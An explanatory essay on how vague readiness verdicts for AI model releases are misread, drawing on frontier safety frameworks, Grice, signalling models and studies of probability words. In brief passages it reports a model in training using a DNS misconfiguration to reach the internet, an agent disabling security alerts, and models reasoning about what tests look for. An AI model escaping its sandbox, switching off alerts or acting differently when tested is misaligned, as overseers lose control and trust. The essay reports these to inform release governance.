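# Ambiguous Readiness Statements and Release Certifications for AI Models

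## Who gives a readiness verdict and who acts on it

AI developers test a model before they release it, and the people who run the tests are often not the people who decide on the release. The testers can report their conclusion as a readiness statement, a short verdict that the model is "ready", "cleared", "approved" or "low risk". Even a sincere statement backed by good evidence may lead to a release that its author would have opposed, because whoever acts on it has to fill in what it leaves out.

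In a hypothetical case, an evaluation team at an AI developer spends three weeks testing a new model as a chat assistant for the company's 2,000 employees. The model's only tool is search, and a filter blocks requests for help with weapons or hacking. The new model does no worse than the previous one. The team's lead writes to the executive who runs the company's products, "The model is ready." Ten days later, he releases it to several million customers and gives it a web browser, access to customers' email and the ability to run code. When she objects that her team never tested any of this, he responds by forwarding her message back to her.

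### Assessors, releasing parties and their documents

An assessor tests a system and reports on it, and can be a person, a team, a firm or another AI model. The releasing party is the person or body that has authority to deploy the model and acts on the assessor's report. Here, the evaluation team is the assessor and the executive is the releasing party.

Some assessors come from outside the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, introduced four that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.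 Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. A reassuring answer to any one of these narrow questions would not amount to a verdict on a release, though a hurried reader could mistake it for one.

If the company in the invented case forbids any release until the evaluation lead has put a "ready" on file, her message is also a sign-off, which is a recorded readiness statement that a release process requires before the next step. A certification is a more formal statement, made by an assessor with recognised standing, that a system meets stated criteria. Anyone who doubts a certification can at least look up the criteria, but the executive had none to look up.

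Developers publish safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and release decisions. Twelve companies had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though the same study notes that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

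A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe system cards as an attempt to record a system's intended uses and limitations, and they consider adoption uneven. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. OpenAI still called it an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

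### OpenAI's release chain in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages that a model moves through. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI's policy is to train frontier models without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before each advance, and at each stage the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

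Every verdict along this chain therefore concerns a model together with its surroundings, which change from stage to stage. In research, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring. Once the model reaches internal deployment, employees can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news report on the November account, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. A "ready" verdict from the research stage does not automatically apply to internal deployment, because some of the restrictions it depended on have been lifted.

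Containment measures can also fail while they are in place. IT之家 reports that on September 20 a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Any earlier judgement that relied on the network block lost its basis that day, however carefully its author had worded it.

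Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence on safeguards and recommends which ones a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations range from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI Leadership, the releasing party, approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. A finding can therefore pass from the testers to the advisory group, which gives its own verdict, before leadership acts on it.

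OpenAI has described its board's role differently over the years. In December 2023, in a statement that ETV Bharat quoted, the company said that Leadership was the decision-maker and the board could reverse its decisions. It later made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could postpone a release until the model met safety criteria, as the Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI also promised the full board periodic briefings. A committee with the power to stop a release may let it proceed after studying the model closely or hardly at all, and an outsider who hears that a model was released "under the committee's oversight" cannot tell which.

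The November account is even less specific. In it, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. "May" could mean that the group sees a selection of cases, or that it is entitled to see any of them. The timing perhaps explains some of this. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The order of recommendation, decision and oversight comes from the text OpenAI was replacing. The November account confirms only that the advisory group and the committee still have a role.

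A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to satisfy California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, staff assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is within acceptable levels, the model may go forward to internal use and deployment, and OpenAI must document why it finds the risk acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI undertakes to update its report on the model if something materially undermines the original reasoning, such as further training that changes the model's capabilities, new integrations that raise the risk, or a serious incident.

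In the invented case, the problem came from the new integrations. If the evaluation lead had filed a justification of this kind, it would probably have included "no email access, no code execution." That would have helped only if the executive had read the justification as well as the message.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share, but warns that each policy is unique. When Stelling and colleagues checked twelve frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the rest, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, got no credit. The scores cover documents as they stood in 2025, and practice inside a company may be better or worse than its documents.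 Still, a colleague can ask a named officer what "ready" meant, which is harder with a committee. In most of the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues could not establish who had the final decision or a veto.

### Threshold, scope and force

The lead and the executive disagree about her message in three separate ways.

They disagree about how safe a model must be to count as "ready". The threshold for a word is the level of risk or evidence at which an assessor is willing to use it. She used "ready" for a model that did no worse than its predecessor. He took it to mean that serious harm was very unlikely, which is a much stronger claim if the predecessor was itself risky. Published frameworks also leave thresholds unclear. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, which Stelling and colleagues attribute partly to words such as "severe" and "acceptable"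 that have no measurable definition. OpenAI's governance framework does put figures on severe harm, setting it at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. But it gives no figure for how probable such an incident would have to be for the residual risk to be unacceptable.

A readiness verdict also depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold only because it could not rule this out. An assessor who works that way withholds "ready" until the evidence excludes the danger, while another with the same test results might write "ready" because they found nothing alarming. The releasing party cannot tell from the word "ready" alone which standard the assessor applied.

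They also disagree about what the model was ready for. A statement's scope is the model version, safeguards, uses, users and risks that the assessor examined. The executive's release gave the model a larger audience, and also a browser, an inbox and a way to run code. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on prompting, connected tools and the other systems it interacts with, so the released model was for practical purposes a system that nobody had tested. The lead also assumed, but never wrote down, that the filter would stay on. This was a condition, meaning something that must hold, or that someone must do, for the statement to apply.

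Evidence from one setting can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is in another. OpenAI cautions in *How we measure alignment* that findings from its internal use reflect how its researchers work and may not apply to other deployments. It also describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers, who had reason to expect good behaviour under observation. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. This is only one study, but if the pattern is general, a comparative claim such as "no worse than the last model" holds up fairly well when the setting changes, while an absolute claim such as "safe" holds up badly. The executive needed the absolute claim, but the lead's evidence was for the comparative one.

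Finally, the lead and the executive disagree about the message's force, meaning whether it reported a finding, recommended a release or authorised one. The lead thought she was reporting that testing was finished and what the results were. The executive treated her message as permission and told his superiors that evaluation had approved the launch. He had the authority to approve it and she did not, but he believed that someone else had already done so. As a result, several million people received the model without anyone quite deciding to release it.

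This can easily happen even where the roles are distinct. In OpenAI's announcement, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend "approving deployment", and Leadership can then "approve or reject" the recommendation. Because the same verb describes both the advice and the decision, an employee who hears that a model "has approval" would need to ask whether it came from the Group or from Leadership.

Clarifying one of these points does little to clarify the others. If the lead had written that the chance of serious harm was below one in ten thousand, the executive would know her threshold but not whether the figure held for customers with email access. If she had instead written "ready for employees, search tool only", he would know the scope but might still wonder whether she was reporting a test result or giving approval.

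### Ambiguous statements and false reports

A release can also go wrong because somebody misreports a clear verdict. In a variant of the invented case, the lead writes, "Ready for employees with the search tool. Do not extend to customers before further tests." A product manager then tells the executive that evaluation has cleared the model for customers. The same bad release follows, but the fault lies with the manager because the lead's statement was not ambiguous.

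One way to tell the two apart is to show both parties the original words. This settles the dispute at once in the changed case, but not in the original case, where both already have the same four words and each can defend a reading. The remedies therefore differ. Requiring people to pass on every verdict in its author's own words would have stopped the manager in the changed case, but in the original case the executive would still have received "The model is ready".

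OpenAI has disclosed a small, real case of an ambiguous instruction. A user told an AI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The agent received the instruction intact but interpreted it more broadly than the user presumably intended.

Some cases fall between the two. If the manager tells the executive only that "evaluation says it's ready", the message is accurate but omits the limits the assessor stated, so a clear statement has become ambiguous by the time it reaches the releasing party. Whoever shortened it bears much of the responsibility, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. This is a common risk whenever a group summarizes other people's findings for its superiors.

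The reader's honesty also matters. An executive who knows that the team tested only a search tool, and cites "ready" anyway, is using the word's ambiguity as cover. An investigator would need evidence of what the executive knew when he read the message to distinguish him from a colleague who honestly misunderstood it.

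## Why one word can permit more than its speaker meant

Much of what "The model is ready" leaves open comes from the word "ready". It is a gradable adjective, like "tall", which means that things can have the quality to a greater or lesser degree. Such a word applies once a thing reaches some standard, which speakers usually leave to context. For example, a tall child is shorter than a short basketball player. "Ready" also needs a purpose. Zucchi, in *Language and logic*, quotes two cases from the philosophers Cappelen and Lepore. In the first, people are discussing exam preparation and Nina says, "John is ready." In the second, three people are dressing to go out in heavy rain, and Nina says the same thing. John may well be ready for the rain but not for the exam.

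Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "John is ready" makes a complete claim. Cappelen and Lepore hold that it expresses only the proposition that John is ready. *From the strange to the bizarre*, a reply to them, proposes that the sentence doesn't express a proposition until someone adds what John is ready for. On that view, nobody can call the evaluation lead's message true or false before settling the purpose. On Cappelen and Lepore's view, the message is true or false as it stands, but it claims too little to tell the executive whether the model may read customers' email, so he still has to supply the purpose.

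Leaving out the purpose also changes what the sentence implies. *What Tipper is Ready for* (2012) points out that "Tipper is ready" implies "Tipper is ready for something", but the reverse does not hold. The lead's tests supported the weaker kind of claim, that the model was ready for the employee trial. Once she left out the trial, only a context she shared with the executive could have kept her sentence within her evidence, and they had no such context.

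English speakers say "almost ready" and "completely ready", but hardly ever "completely tall". This suggests that "ready" is like "closed" or "flat", whose standard is the end of a scale, so a thing is ready when no preparation is left. If so, the word sounds more exact than it is, because each reader decides separately which preparations count.

### Conditions that nobody mentions

The executive took the absence of limits in the message to mean that there were none. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he began by noting that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree, and he set out maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the reply is "I'm going to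 the supermarket in five minutes." A competent listener gathers that the milk has run out and that more is coming, although the speaker said neither.

Under Grice's first maxim of Quantity, a speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires. The executive can therefore reason that the lead, knowing he decides on releases, would have told him if the model were fit only for employees. Because she did not, he can conclude that no such limit exists. Under the maxim of Quality, a speaker does not say things for which she lacks adequate evidence. Having read "ready" as "ready for customers", he can then wrongly infer that her team's three weeks of testing covered customer use.

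The lead was following the maxims too. Grice's second maxim of Quantity rules out giving more information than the exchange requires, and *Grice's System*, a summary of his theory, also lists "Be brief". She assumed that everybody knew about the employee trial and the filter, so she didn't mention them. But she and the executive didn't share an understanding of what Grice called the accepted purpose of the exchange, because she was closing a trial while he was preparing a launch.

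In a live conversation, the reader could have asked "ready for what?", and the answer "for employees" would have blocked the inference. Later readers of a forwarded message don't have that chance. Grice's account explains why the inference is reasonable, but finding out how often people draw it would take experiments on readers. The account also assumes that the speaker is cooperating, so a reader who suspects that the speaker wants a particular outcome should be less reassured when the speaker states no limits.

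### What a mismatch in thresholds costs

Suppose a company gains 2 units by releasing a model and loses 100 if a serious failure follows. If *p* is the chance of such a failure, the expected gain from release is 2 − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 2%. The assessor uses "ready" for any chance below 5%, but the releasing party takes it to mean below 1%, which would make the expected gain more than 1 unit. If the true chance is 4%, the assessor honestly writes "ready", the releasing party reasonably goes ahead, and the company has an expected loss of 2 units.

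Neither party would find a mistake by checking its own work, and they would learn of it only slowly, through experience. If each release has a 4% chance of serious failure, there is about a two-in-three chance that ten releases will pass without one. By then both parties would probably think they understood each other well.

Disclosing the 5% threshold would prevent this bad release, but the word "ready" still wouldn't help the releasing party decide. If every chance of failure from 0 to 5% were equally likely, a model called ready would have an average chance of 2.5%, and the releasing party would lose half a unit on average by releasing it. He would have to refuse every model that the assessor called ready, including those with a 1% chance of failure. To inform this decision, the assessor has to lower the threshold to 2% or report the estimate itself.

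People can arrive at different thresholds without anyone being careless. In *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, Franke argues that a word can be vague across a population because speakers have learned it differently and perceive things differently. Evaluators who have spent years looking for failures could easily have a different threshold from product managers who have spent years shipping software.

The example assumes that somebody knows the chance of failure and that gains and harms can be measured in the same unit. It also assumes that all the harm falls on the company. If half of the 100 units of harm fell on outsiders and the releasing party ignored that half, he would break even at a 4% chance of failure instead of 2%. No definition of "ready" would settle his disagreement with an assessor who counted the harm to everyone.

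### Five approvals of five different parts

A large release may need several approvals, each for a part of the system. Suppose that five reviewers work independently and each is 95% sure that their own part is sound. The chance that all five parts are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, though a releasing party who sees five approvals may feel at least 95% sure of the whole. To justify that confidence, each reviewer would have to be about 99% sure. With twenty parts at 95% each, the chance that all are sound falls to about 36%.

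If each reviewer's 95% is accurate, the chance that all five parts are sound is between 75% and 95%, whether or not the faults are independent. It could be as high as 95% if the same hidden fault would spoil all five parts at once, and it would be 75% if the possible faults never occurred together.

The releasing party may read five signatures as five opinions on a single question. Five independent experts who examine the same part and all find it sound do give more assurance than one. But a form with five signatures looks the same whether the signers examined the same part or different parts, unless it also records what each person examined.

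An unsound part may not cause a serious failure. But with the gains and losses in the earlier example, release would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in eleven unsound systems failed seriously. The calculation also leaves out faults between parts, such as a filter and an email tool that each work alone but not together. No reviewer in the example has examined those faults, so 77% may be too high.

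### Advice from an assessor who wants the release

This section has so far assumed that the assessor and the releasing party want the same thing. But an assessor inside a developer may want a wider release than the evidence supports, for instance because her bonus depends on it, and the releasing party will then discount what she tells him. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled such advice and found that a better-informed adviser whose interests differ from the listener's in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

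In a standard version of the model, the quality of an AI system is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the assessor observes it. The releasing party chooses how widely to release, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everyone. He wants the release to match the quality, and his loss is the square of the gap between them. The assessor wants the release to exceed the quality by 0.1, and her loss is the square of the distance from that target. She can send any message without penalty, and he cannot check whether it is true.

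The speaker cannot credibly report the model's exact quality. If the listener believed her figures, she would add 0.1 to each. He would learn to subtract 0.1, she would then add 0.2, and the figures would soon be meaningless. Two coarse messages can stay credible, because she could exaggerate only by switching from one to the other, which may take the release further than even she wants.

Let "ready" cover every quality above a cut-off *a*, and "not ready" everything below. When the releasing party hears "not ready", his best choice is the average quality in that range, *a*/2. When he hears "ready", it is (1 + *a*)/2. At a quality of exactly *a*, the assessor must like these two releases equally, or she would move the line. Her preferred release there is *a* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

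*a* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4, so *a* = 0.3.

He releases at 0.15 after "not ready" and at 0.65 after "ready". A third message is impossible. The same balance must hold at every dividing line, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.4 and *L* + 0.8, and these can add up to 1 only if *L* is negative. A bias below one-twelfth would allow three messages, and a bias of a quarter or more would rule out even two.

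"Ready" thus covers 70% of systems, including many poor ones. A releasing party who wrongly thought the assessor impartial would expect the line at 0.5 and release at 0.75, which is 0.1 above the average quality of the systems the assessor calls ready. If the assessor were equally biased towards caution, the line would be at 0.7, and "ready" would justify a release at 0.85. The same word from two assessors with the same evidence can therefore call for quite different responses.

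In this example, even biased advice reduces the releasing party's average squared error by 63% compared with no advice, and the assessor gains too. However, the releasing party can always ignore the assessor, and if he does, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, which is why two is only the maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

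In the model, both parties know the size and direction of the bias, but colleagues in a real company can only guess at them. The listener in the model also cannot verify what the speaker says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with ones in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Attaching test logs brings an assessor closer to the second situation, and a reader who knows that the logs exist can treat a missing one as bad news.

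An assessor who expects to give only a short verdict may also test in less detail. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) asks why an adviser would gather detail that she intends to withhold when a cheaper, less detailed study would lead to the same outcome. An assessor who will report only whether quality exceeds 0.3 has little reason to measure it more finely. If this happens in practice, a releasing party who later asks for the full results will find that they add little to the verdict.

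### Coarse words and vague words

In Crawford and Sobel's model, "ready" is coarse because it covers everything from 0.3 to 1, but it is not vague, because both parties know the cutoff. The economist Barton Lipman draws this distinction in *Why is Language Vague?* (2025), where he calls a word precise if it describes a well-defined set of things and vague if it does not. "Above six feet" is less informative than "6 foot 2", but both are precise, whereas "tall" is vague. Anyone a thousandth of an inch shorter than a tall person seems to be tall too, and repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a person one inch high is tall. The same reasoning applies to "ready", since a model that fails one more test in ten thousand than a ready model is surely still ready.

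Lipman shows that vague language cannot do better than precise language in a standard model of communication where speaker and listener want the same outcome. He models a vague speaker as one who sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same observation. The result of this mixing is an average of the results of several precise ways of speaking, so it cannot be better than the best of them.

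In his example, someone has to pick up a stranger, Mr. X, at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. A friend who knows Mr. X's height can send one of two words. The best plan is to use one word for heights above the population median and the other for heights below it, and to approach the tallest or shortest person accordingly. With two other people waiting and all heights equally likely, this succeeds about 58% of the time. Another stable arrangement uses one word for middling heights and the other for both extremes. A listener who hears the word for extremes has to pick at random between the tallest and the shortest person, and the arrangement succeeds only about 43% of the time overall.

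Lipman also considers a speaker whose choice of words depends on something that the listener cannot observe and that has no bearing on the decision. For example, a strict assessor and a lenient one may use "ready" differently. In the model, the speaker and listener can always do at least as well by agreeing on one usage. Lipman, whose paper's whole abstract is "I don't know", takes this result as a sign that the models are missing something, not as a reason for people to stop speaking vaguely.

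One possible defence of vague language is that it covers circumstances the parties cannot foresee, as when a contract requires "taking appropriate care", though Lipman sees no plausible model of this yet. The defence applies poorly to "ready". A vague duty still binds the other party when something unforeseen happens, but "ready" is a vague permission, which leaves him free to do as he likes. An assessor who worries about tools that nobody has thought of yet would do better to write "ready while appropriate monitoring stays in place" than "ready".

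In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) defend vagueness on other grounds. On the account they discuss, a vague word can tell a listener strictly more than a precise one. An assessor who believes that the chance of failure is probably near 4%, but could be far from it, conveys this with "around 4%". Saying "between 3% and 5%" would overstate her certainty, and "between 0 and 10%" would hide her best guess. Lipman replies that this argument depends on speakers finding it harder to report their beliefs directly. An assessor who can write down a range and her confidence in it has less need of the vague word. He also doubts that people always have precise beliefs to report, and an evaluator facing a new kind of model may not have them.

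These results concern parties with shared interests. Lipman acknowledges other work in which noise in communication helps people with different interests share information, so a precise definition of "ready" may not improve communication between a cautious evaluator and an eager product team.

### The case for short verdicts

A one-word answer can still be a good one when the releasing party can only release or refuse. In the earlier example, he should release whenever the chance of failure is below 2%, so a "ready" that both sides define as "below 2%" is all he needs. Learning that the chance is 0.7% would not change his decision. But if wider access raised the loss from a failure to 200, the break-even chance would fall to 1%, and knowing that the chance is below 2% would no longer be enough for him to decide. It would also not be enough if he could choose a smaller release or a stronger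 filter.

Coarse grades can leave the public better informed than exact ones. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study voluntary certification that takes the applicant time and effort. A firm of middling quality will not apply for a certificate showing that it barely passed, but it may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better firms. The public then learns less about each certified firm but learns something about many more firms.

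In their simplest case, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose applying costs 0.4 on the same scale. Under exact grading, a firm of quality *x* that is just willing to apply earns *x* − 0.4. If it stayed away, it would earn *x*/2, the average quality of the firms that don't apply. These payoffs are equal at *x* = 0.8, so only the top fifth apply. With a pass mark of 0.5, the top half apply, and the public's average squared error falls from about 0.043 to 0.021. An "honours" scheme, which gives exact scores to the best firms and a plain pass to the next group, reduces it to about 0.011. Exact grading beats pass-fail in this case if applying costs less than about 0.31, but Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that some coarse scheme always beats exact grading.

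The argument depends on voluntary participation, so grades should be finer where certification is compulsory. Consistent with this, only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact ones. But five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may prefer detail for other reasons.

For AI, Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse verdicts is strongest when an external evaluator needs a developer's consent to test a model and the developer might refuse if the detailed results would be made public. It gives no reason for a company's own evaluation team to send its executives a bare "ready", because the company can require the tests. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly and that readers know the pass mark.

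They also assume that the certifier wants to inform the public. They cite earlier work by Lizzeri in which a profit-seeking certifier passes all but the very worst applicants, because nearly all applicants will then pay. Readers learn almost nothing from such a pass, and it can look exactly like one from an honest certifier. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, likewise trace the coarseness of credit ratings to agencies' pursuit of revenue, although they find that coarse ratings may still benefit society overall.

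## Experiments on how people read words of likelihood and approval

In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed on the wording, the Board of National Estimates, recounted what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* nearly fourteen years later. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

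About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and a committee of the intelligence agencies had approved it. They had all accepted the same words, but at least the board members had quite different odds in mind. Kent found this more disturbing than the chairman's misreading. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, so he had to wonder what the board had agreed on in the others. Five reviewers who sign a form saying "ready" could also mean different things by the word.

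Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "About even" was the middle band. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They used "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

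Some of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart and others laughed at it. A group he nicknamed the poets objected that it gave language a false precision. He conceded one of their points, that a careless reader may miss a careful writer's meaning anyway, and gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

Kent's story is one man's recollection of one phrase, but a survey in another CIA paper, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supports it. The survey found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

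### The climate panel's likelihood words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did publish a chart like Kent's. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community $10 each to read 13 sentences from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

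One group saw only the words. Another could open the official table whenever they liked. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

Few readers understood the terms as officially defined. Among those who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who had the table available. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and 64% of readers put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

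Double negatives may explain some of this. The researchers had rewritten four of the sentences to balance the number of positive and negative terms, and three of the six "unlikely" sentences ended up with a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives would give a number at the wrong end of the scale. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain much.

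A much larger study gave similar results. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a survey that he and three colleagues published in 2014, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as less extreme than the IPCC authors intended, with probabilities much closer to 50%. Health research shows the same tendency. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, pooled studies in which people assigned numbers to such terms. On average, they took "rare" to mean a 10% risk and "very likely" to mean 84%, with wide variation around both.

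For an AI release, this error would often be on the cautious side. In the earlier example, releasing the model was worthwhile only if the chance of serious failure was below 2%. Suppose the assessor believes the chance is 1% and writes that serious failure is "very unlikely". An executive who reads this as 33%, or even 10%, will refuse to release a model that he should have released. This error therefore does not explain well why the executive in the invented case read too much safety into a message. But he may not be typical, and readers differ enough that some will infer much less risk than the assessor meant, as Kent's chairman did.

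The pull towards 50% also depends on how people are using the word. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Teigen and colleagues in which people most often associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that never happen. An "improbable" exam grade, for example, was one that no student had received. So an executive might put an "unlikely" failure at 30% when asked for a number, and still plan the launch as though it had been ruled out.

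### What printing the numbers changes

When Budescu and his co-authors put numerical ranges in the text, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, but at least half of these readers still gave estimates above the 10% limit stated in the text. In the 2014 survey, average consistency with the official ranges was 27% with a linked table and 40% with numbers in the text.

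The IPCC's overlapping ranges may be part of the trouble. Anything above 90% is both "very likely" and "likely", but readers may reasonably assume that an author who writes "likely" means less than 90%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) instead used the US intelligence community's current standard, which has ranges that don't overlap, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". The study gave 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from real intelligence reports in one of four formats.

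The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
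| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared under the cursor | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

The linked table did little because most people didn't open it. Only 47% clicked on it even once, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. In the 2014 climate survey, people opened the table about one time in eight. In the intelligence study, the overlap was only 44% even among readers who used the table, well below the overlap among all readers who were given brackets.

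A safety framework that defines "low risk" in an appendix is much like the linked table, because readers have to look up the definition. An executive deciding on a launch has more reason to do so than a volunteer filling in an online survey, but is also busier and may not know the definition exists. Whoever writes the verdict can avoid the problem by putting the number in the sentence.

The order of the word and the number also affects how people read them. According to the *Guidance*, Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range, much as they did when they saw only the word. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. An assessor who uses both should probably write the number first.

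Readers also notice how wide a range is. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw a narrow range beside "very likely" gave ranges about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the official range. An assessor can therefore show how sure she is by writing "1–2%" when she has good evidence and "0.5–8%" when she doesn't.

Another remedy is to leave out the numbers and change the official definitions to match how people already understand the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that many organisations have drawn up word lists of this kind but have tested few of them. They set new cut-offs based on how American respondents understood the words, then checked these against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with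 26% for the IPCC's. Printing the numbers did about as well in the 2014 survey.

This remedy has a serious drawback for release decisions, though. People's natural readings stay away from 0 and 100%, so "very unlikely" would have to cover a wider range, but the important distinctions in AI risk are at the bottom of the scale. The existing lists are already too coarse there. Kent's lowest band runs from 2% to 12% and the intelligence standard's "very unlikely" from 5% to 20%, so if the break-even chance of failure is 2%, neither term could justify a release. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both 1% and 9%, although the executive should release at 1% and refuse at 9%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that institutions that handle rare events may need to reserve some words for ranges as narrow as 0–1%.

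All these experiments measure whether a reader recovers the number the writer intended, not whether the number is right or whether the reader understands what it is a probability of. The Illinois volunteers read that an ocean current was very unlikely to undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. As the researchers point out, two people can agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree on what counts as large and abrupt. A verdict that "serious harm is very unlikely (1–2%)" has the same weakness unless the assessor also states which harms are serious, over what period and among how many users.

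Analysts can get used to writing this way. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, whose manager, Barnes, had analysts add a score out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted, fearing that readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically, but came to accept the numbers over time. Barnes also reported that the unit paid more attention to its judgements. This is only one manager's report on his own unit, but it suggests that objections like the poets' can fade with practice.

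### Differences between speakers and listeners

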